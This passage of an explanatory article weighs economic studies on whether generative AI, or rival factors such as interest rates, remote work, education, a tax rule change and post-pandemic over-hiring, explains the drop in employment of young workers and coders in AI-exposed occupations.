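| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |
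| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |

Professional, information and financial services account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but 22% in the survey, so the sample overrepresents the industries where exposed young workers have done worst. This can't fully explain the difference between the two sources, because they show opposite results within education, health and public administration.

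The economists reply that part of the difference may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed the population weights for 2024, and it advises against comparing totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights widens the survey's gap to 4.7 points, or 4.2 for full-time employees, which is still about a third of the ADP figure. The survey data also end in 2024, and the ADP gap has since grown to about 20 points. The economists accept that the size of the gap seems specific to their sample. They worry that young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it, in which case the sample would show a loss of jobs when workers had only changed employers.

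The survey and the ADP sample both show a decline in professional, information and financial services, the group most relevant to developers because it includes software companies. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment in the most exposed quintile of that group fell by 8% in the survey, with a margin of about 4 points either way, and by 6% in the ADP sample. The nationally representative survey therefore supports a real decline among exposed young workers in these industries, although those workers include accountants and customer service staff as well as developers.

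## Is AI the cause?

ChatGPT came out while several other changes were affecting the same occupations. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom, many offices had gone partly remote, and a new tax rule had raised the cost of employing developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to estimate AI's causal effect, but they test other explanations by checking whether the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations remains among occupations that are alike in some other respect.

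The table shows how these controls change the estimate of how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers only firms with ADP records back to January 2018, so that the economists can also examine the years before the pandemic.

| Control | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
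| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | ±8 |
| Job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | ±11 |

A control that fully explained the gap would bring the estimate close to zero. Only education changes it much.

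### Interest rates and timing

The main evidence that interest rates are the cause comes from job advertisements. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million US postings collected by the data company Lightcast. They found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began its steepest rate rises in forty years that March, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have also found that postings in exposed occupations weakened before ChatGPT's release.

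Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that companies could have reacted to a chatbot so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

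A general hiring slowdown can also look like a problem specific to the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because each gains as many workers as it loses.

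This aging effect explains why young workers suffer most when hiring slows, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. The two economists attribute that difference to interest rates. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with under 2% in the least exposed.

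Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not separate young workers from old. It may miss what higher rates did to software companies in 2022, so the unchanged estimate in the table is weak evidence against the interest-rate explanation. The gap also kept widening after rates had leveled off and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence. As for aging, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new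 hires.

In the Stanford study's within-firm comparison, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. They also attribute the steep drop in young developers' employment to several causes. Much of that drop came before mid-2023, so AI may have had little to do with a large part of it.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

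Unemployment records also show the decline starting in early 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly state data to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming unemployment benefits. Workers in AI-exposed groups normally face a much lower risk than others, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. Risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI was the cause and its use was spreading, the risk should have kept rising.

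The shrinking advantage also tracks the interest rate. When Frank and colleagues assume AI's effect began in November 2022 and ignore interest rates, exposure to AI appears to raise unemployment risk a great deal. The effect becomes insignificant once they allow exposed occupations to respond to interest rates differently from other occupations.

Benefit claims come from people who have lost a job, so they leave out graduates who never found one. This gap is serious because the payroll data show young workers losing ground through reduced hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in the most exposed jobs compared with earlier classes, a shortfall that began before ChatGPT. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a wider problem for new graduates. In a few states, including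 California and Washington, computing departed from the national pattern. Unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose there after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues say that timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI in those states.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see an earlier decline in their data. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Since peaking in mid-2020, this relative employment has fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the gap between the two groups was roughly what it had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points took the most exposed occupations below that baseline. The economists argue that if the decline were only a correction after the pandemic boom,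 it should have stopped in late 2022.

In the same figures, the relative decline averaged about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The argument that AI caused the later decline therefore depends on the earlier cause having ended as AI's effect began.

### Education

Occupations exposed to AI employ many more graduates. In the least exposed quintile, college graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate halves from −18 points to −9. With all the controls together, it is −8, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the larger sample of firms observed since 2021, the education control alone reduces the estimate from −19 points to −6.

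Education may be a confounder, a separate cause that coincides with AI exposure. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may have learned less, or employers may have needed fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen because they hire graduates, and the smaller estimate would be closer to AI's effect.

But AI may also affect jobs through education. If AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn in college, it will do the most damage in occupations that hire graduates. Controlling for education then removes part of AI's own effect, just as a study of smoking would understate the harm if it compared only people with equally healthy lungs. In that case, the larger estimate is better. The Stanford economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

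The Stanford study's more detailed results give some support to both AI and a weak market for graduates as causes. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. A problem confined to graduates cannot explain that pattern. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure made little difference. Most software developers have degrees, so the weak market for graduates is a serious rival explanation for them.

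Some evidence also suggests that AI has not devalued what colleges teach. Frank and colleagues compared three million course syllabi with the tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with those tasks found their first jobs slightly sooner than other graduates. However, students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

### Remote work

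Remote work may make beginners less attractive to employers, because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, cite research that found software engineers received 18% more feedback when they worked near their teammates, with the largest gains for young and recently hired engineers.

Lambert and Schindler use 243 million hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. When AI exposure and remote work are analysed separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the same regression includes both, the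 effect of remote work remains, but most of the effect of AI exposure disappears.

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues get the opposite answer. Controlling for the same remote-work measure reduces their estimate only from −18 points to −15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. It may matter that Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by job title and work history, while the Stanford team defines it by age. The Stanford team also finds slower growth in AI-exposed occupations among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

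AI exposure and remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Few occupations score high on one and low on the other, so estimates of each factor's effect depend largely on a small number of unusual occupations. Software developers rank near the top on both, so comparing occupations cannot show which of the two reduced their hiring.

Comparing firms might help show whether AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler found that firms advertising remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than otherwise similar firms. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterward.

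Even studies of job advertisements conflict. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Lambert and Schindler, using data from the same supplier, found that postings in these occupations asking for three years' experience or less fell relative to those asking for more. They measured seniority by the experience employers asked for, while Iscenko and Curto Millet used labels that Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions.

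### Taxes and over-hiring in software

Two more explanations apply mainly to developers. The first is a change in US tax law. Companies used to deduct research spending, including developers' salaries, from their taxable income immediately, but from the 2022 tax year they had to spread the deduction over five years. A company with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developer salaries previously had no taxable profit. In the rule's first year, it could deduct at most a fifth of those salaries, which left at least $800,000 of taxable income.

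There is little evidence on the rule's effects. Crane and Soto mention one study that found a fall in research spending and another that found no fall in companies' internal research. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment.

Over-hiring is easier to see. Crane and Soto report that employment at software publishers grew almost 9% a year before the pandemic and more than 10% a year from early 2020 to October 2022, then stopped growing. Job postings for developers on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and have been mostly flat since. Total employment in industries with many coders is now about where it would be if its pre-pandemic growth had continued, as one would expect if these industries had over-hired and then corrected.

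Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the tax and over-hiring explanations by pointing out that their estimate barely changes when they exclude computer occupations. But that can't show what caused the decline in developer jobs. If taxes and over-hiring explained the whole decline, the estimate for other occupations would be the same.

### The Federal Reserve study of coders

Crane and Soto study coders of all ages directly, using the government's monthly household survey. Before ChatGPT, coder employment grew about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for private employment overall. Since then it has grown about 1% a year, 3.9 percentage points less than before, and it has stopped growing in the industries that employ coders most heavily.

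Some of the slowdown could come from trouble in those industries, so Crane and Soto estimate how coder employment would have changed if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. For example, if 60% of coders work in software services, which grows by 5%, and 40% work in banking, which does not grow, coder employment should rise by 3% (0.6 × 5%). If it rises by only 1%, the missing 2 points are specific to coders. They leave coders out when they measure each industry's growth, so that a fall in coder hiring does not lower the estimate.

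Coders were already falling behind this benchmark by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, and since then they have fallen behind by an additional 3.2 points a year. Industry trends therefore explain less than a fifth of the 3.9-point slowdown.

The method removes the effects of interest rates and over-hiring only if they affected coders and their colleagues equally. If companies had hired too many developers in particular, the correction would look like a shock specific to coders. The effect of the tax rule would look the same. However, Crane and Soto find a similar slowdown in industries with relatively few coders, where the rule probably mattered less.

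The gap between actual and predicted coder employment widens noticeably only in mid-2024. Crane and Soto find this timing plausible because companies needed time to see what the models could do, and it fits the timing of Stanford's within-firm results. But a statistical test for sudden changes in the series finds a break in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect the test is merging the end of the pandemic with a later change.

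The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto make the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates remain negative, but about half lose statistical significance. Leaving out software developers makes little difference, so the slowdown is not confined to them.

Growth that is 3 points lower for three years implies a shortage of roughly 500,000 coders:

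5.8 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000

Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected would have found other work, perhaps in management or other jobs that now use coding skills more. The figure also leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by raising productivity. And some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to replace coders, before it had made anyone more productive.

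### Evidence from other data

Studies that find no effect on employment mostly cover workers of all ages. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Yale Budget Lab examined the whole US labor market in 2025 and found no break in employment trends since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's March 2026 paper on observed exposure, by Massenkoff and McCrory, compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs with unemployment in jobs with no exposure. The gap had grown by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points. These results are compatible with Stanford's, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a fall in their employment hardly changes the total. Entry-level hiring did slow on Anthropic's measure, according to the training company AI CERTs.

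In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) studies employment among workers aged 22 to 24, grouping them by industry and state instead of occupation. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The data are government administrative records, so the result does not depend on which firms use ADP. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. However, hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and companies adopted AI so slowly that it is hard to see how AI caused such an early drop. Grouping by industry also counts a software company's young receptionists along with its young developers.

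Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark, which combines surveys of actual AI use with administrative records, found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Age cannot explain why this differs from Stanford's result. Employment of early-career workers had fallen in Denmark too, but Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the study's comparisons ruled out AI as the cause. The study's two years end in late 2024, only months after the gap in US coder employment began to widen. Frank and colleagues cite a second wave of Danish data that still shows no effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support them. But Stanford's payroll data also show little change in pay, so the later Danish result does not settle whether employers there are hiring fewer young people because of AI.
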